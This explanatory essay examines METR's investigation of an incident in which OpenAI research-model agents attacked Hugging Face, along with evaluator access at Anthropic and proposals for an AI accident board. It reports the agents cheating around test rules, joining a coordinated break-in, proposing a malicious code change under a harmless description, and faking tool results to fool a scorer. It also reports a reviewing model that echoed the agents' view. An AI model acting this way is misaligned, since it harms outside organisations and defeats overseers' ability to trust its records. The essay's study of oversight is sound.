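The investigators also described part of the prompt, whose exact text OpenAI's account had not included. They reported that each agent was instructed to use one particular vulnerability and told it would fail if it used another approach. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it, so unclear wording is a poor explanation for the cheating. But a rule about which vulnerability to use is narrower than an order to stay out of other companies' systems.

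Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, which makes it hard to blame a few faulty runs. But the agents were reading one another's messages and taking assignments from one another, so this doesn't show that 90% would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

The investigators answered OpenAI's added question by finding that the test had contributed to the behavior. An estimated 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding is well supported, but it also suits OpenAI because it points to a flaw in the test. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behavior, so the investigators couldn't check OpenAI's admission that it had rewarded cheating.

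### What the terms left out

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the agents' use of message boards during training since May and their break-ins into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators also could not examine whether the attack fit a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and staff performed.

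The investigators could not run the main model, an unreleased OpenAI research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. This was the most serious limit on finding a cause. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the kind of rerun that had led Anthropic to withdraw its main conclusion about its own incidents. The investigators could report what the agents wrote about their motives, but could not change one condition and see whether the behavior stopped.

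The investigators also could not read most of the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens and about 32 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts that long. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents.

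Sol overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

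A second model could have checked a sample of Sol's work. OpenAI would probably not want to send secret transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run another company's freely downloadable model on its own computers. The investigators could also have planted transcripts whose contents they already knew, to measure how much Sol missed.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that agents had faked while practicing how to fool the scorer. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more skillful one would have been harder to spot. Hugging Face's records provide a partial check on OpenAI's. The company counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges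 independent root-cause investigations*. But the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems too, so investigators couldn't assume that every log there was intact.

OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators said nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it.

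### Whether an invited investigator is independent

Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates, approved the questions and kept the power to delete evidence, and could then claim credit for an independent investigation. They added that OpenAI could refuse to invite METR next time. The investigators acknowledged this pressure, writing that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders and that this had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Even investigators who work for free want to be invited back, which gives them a reason to please the company, much as the pollution auditors in Gujarat had a reason to please the plants that might rehire them.

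*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) criticizes METR more broadly, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that a company can revoke any authority it grants.

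The last objection seems the strongest. Few people can interpret these transcripts, and many of those who can will know one another. The NTSB also relies on manufacturers' engineers, but it decides who takes part and what they investigate, which METR could not do at OpenAI.

In OpenAI's defense, the company supplied more data when the investigators said they needed it, and the published report was unflattering and quoted many of the agents' own words. Cotra, one of the investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions and to judge the investigators. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the OpenAI report about as well as the people who wrote it. That is a good defense of claims supported by printed excerpts, but a weaker one of claims that depend on Sol's reading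 of unpublished transcripts, especially since METR did not publish its prompts or code.

### What METR had asked for

The day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms, METR had proposed that companies log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder describes the access it wanted. The OpenAI investigation provided only some of it:

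| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and reproduce the behavior | Could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| Read complete transcripts or inspect the environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | No |
| Retrain a model without parts of its data | No |

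An *ablation* means retraining a model without some of its data. If a model trained without the episodes that rewarded cheating stops attacking other systems, those episodes probably contributed. This is the most direct test of a cause in training, but repeating all of a large model's training could cost far more than the rest of the investigation. Investigators could sometimes repeat only a late stage or test a smaller model, which might behave differently. METR spent six days at OpenAI and expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

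METR had also worked inside several companies before the attack. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. All four gave METR access to internal models and their written reasoning. The companies could decide which nonpublic evidence appeared in the public report but had "no editorial control". METR documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Covering several companies made it harder for any one of them to present such behavior as a competitor's problem, but the report did not trace each incident to its cause.

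### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in giving outsiders continuing access. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up the right to veto publication. It could require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR could tell readers whether it thought a redaction was justified.

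The October terms were a clear improvement on earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published five days later but had begun under the old arrangement. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked their review entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, so the veto had no visible effect in this case, but readers could know that only because METR disclosed it.

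The first results of METR's wider access came on November 5. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. Anthropic did not stop them from publishing that disagreement.

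METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping other developers. METR described Anthropic's right to redact as covering any nonpublic information, which is broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. Readers learned METR's conclusions but could check much less of the reasoning than they could for the Hugging Face attack.

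Both November reports concern how quickly AI is speeding up AI research and the resulting risks, so they don't test METR's ability to diagnose an incident at Anthropic. But there is already some evidence that outside scrutiny helps. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only while collecting files for METR.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for this work itself but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help businesses use Claude. If a customer's agent misbehaved, Accenture could therefore be both the developer's evaluator and a partner in the deployment.

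### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Outside investigators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

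The two sides give incompatible explanations for the dismissals. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the attack. In an Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

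Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but would not put in writing, that it fired him because of the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni said the company had fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what outside auditors could see.

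OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the three former employees have their own reputations to defend, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can fairly dismiss someone for giving an evaluator information that the agreement didn't cover. But if Korbak's account is accurate, other employees now have a reason to tell outside investigators as little as possible, and an investigator can't tell how much an interviewee is holding back.

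A written agreement could reduce this risk by listing what employees may share and naming someone to settle doubtful cases quickly. It could also bar the company from punishing anyone who follows those rules. The law provides only limited protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Its list of recipients doesn't include private evaluators such as METR.

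### Which tests need whose permission

The access an investigator needs depends on which diagnosis is in dispute:

| Diagnosis | Test that could establish it | Access required | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Rerun the case without the target or unusual instructions, and compare other models | Exact model version, transcript, instructions and tools | Developer, toolmaker and deployer |
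| Flawed incentives in training | Search for rewarded misconduct, then retrain without those episodes | Training data, reward records and computing power | Whichever company trained or fine-tuned the model |
| Flawed incentives in use | Keep the model and change only the target or instructions | Targets, system instructions, fee terms and staff messages | Deployer and toolmaker |
| Misconfiguration | Compare the settings with what staff intended, then rerun with the intended settings | Change logs, permissions and cloud records | Deployer and cloud host |
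| Influence from other agents | Rerun one agent with and without the others' messages | Records of every agent and their shared systems | Each company running the agents or systems |

A court or regulator can sometimes order a company to provide access it has refused. Without such an order, any company named in a table row can block part of the test by refusing access.

A team with the access METR had at Anthropic would still face limits in investigating the debt-collection agent that invented a court hearing. It could rerun the developer's model and search the training data for cases where threats were rewarded, but it could not find out who at the lender had switched the court filter to "log only", or what managers had said about the 30% recovery target. The toolmaker could refuse to say whether it had retrained the model. Even if the developer still had the transcript, its contract with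 the toolmaker might prevent it from showing the debtor's file to an outsider.

This uneven access could bias the result. Investigators who can search a developer's training records but not a lender's email will find more of the developer's mistakes. A developer that expects this has a reason not to invite them. The Hugging Face investigation avoided the problem because OpenAI was both developer and deployer, but in most commercial disputes those will be different companies.

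### An accident board for AI

Some critics of the OpenAI investigation want AI companies to accept the kind of access the NTSB has, and want that access to be compulsory after serious incidents. The closest American precedent in computing is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. Its members were government officials and private security experts.

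The board's best-known report, published in 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's servers. It found that the attack had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also corrected the company's account of the cause. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial digital key. Microsoft told the board that November that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024, shortly before the board finished its review. The outside review probably hastened the public correction.

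The board also had clear weaknesses. It had no power to compel evidence, and its private members worked part-time while holding jobs in the industry. It never reviewed the SolarWinds hacking campaign, although the executive order that created it required it to begin there. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members, which ended its inquiry into Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. The department could do this without a vote in Congress because Congress had never established the board by law.

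Existing bills and laws provide only part of what an AI accident board would need. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Energy Department demand an advanced model's code, training data and weights. The bill is meant for testing models before release, but the same access would help investigators after an incident. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report some critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but doesn't set up an independent body to investigate them.

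AI lacks several of the conditions that make the NTSB's model work:

- No US rule comparable to the one for flight recorders requires companies to record AI agents, and the faked entries at OpenAI show that an agent may be able to alter its own record.
- METR has no subpoena power and can only ask.
- METR's published conclusions have no special protection from use in lawsuits, which gives companies a reason to narrow its questions.
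- METR has only six people inside Anthropic, and a government board would compete for the same specialists with companies that can pay much more.

AI investigators could study a preserved model as air crash investigators study wreckage, with the advantage that they could run the model thousands of times under different conditions. OpenAI encrypted its research model but let nobody run it. An AI board would need the power to order a company to preserve a model and run it in a secure facility.

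The board would also need authority over deployers and toolmakers, which may be banks, hospitals or small software firms that already have their own regulators. It would have to be selective, because METR documented 44 incidents in one pilot study, and a board that examined every false statement or deleted file would have no time for the serious cases. The board should choose its own cases, since a developer will prefer to investigate incidents it can explain.

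Such a board seems worthwhile for investigating attacks on outside organizations, serious injuries and failures that could recur across many customers. It would do little for one debtor who lost a few hundred dollars, unless many people made similar complaints about the same agent. If courts treated its reports as they treat the NTSB's, victims could at least use the transcripts and test results as evidence.

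### Who appoints the investigator

An investigator doesn't have to work for a permanent board. The main alternatives differ in who controls the appointment and the money:

| Investigator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Invited by a laboratory | Can start within days, with help from staff | The company limits the questions and may not invite the investigator again |
| Appointed by a regulator | Can have legal power to demand access | May look only for violations and keep the evidence confidential |
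| Funded jointly | No single company controls the fee | Still needs permission, and the funders may share an interest in leniency |
| Appointed by a court | Can use evidence that the judge orders both sides to produce | Usually arrives long after the incident, and only if someone sues |

The European Union already has a version of the regulator's option. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. But it may evaluate a model only to check compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The power covers only the model's provider, so the experts would need another way to obtain a deployer's targets and settings.

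How well joint funding protects an investigator's independence depends heavily on who contributes. If only AI developers pay into the fund, they may all prefer an investigator who blames customers. Including deployers and insurers would bring in companies with opposing interests. Even then, whoever runs the fund should choose the investigator and pay somebody else to repeat a sample of the tests, as in the Gujarat experiment.

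A court-appointed expert has the best chance of seeing both sides' evidence in a dispute between a developer and a deployer, but the judge can't recreate transcripts that a company deleted before anyone sued. An invited investigator can secure such transcripts in the first week if the agreement requires the company to keep them and lets a later investigator use them.
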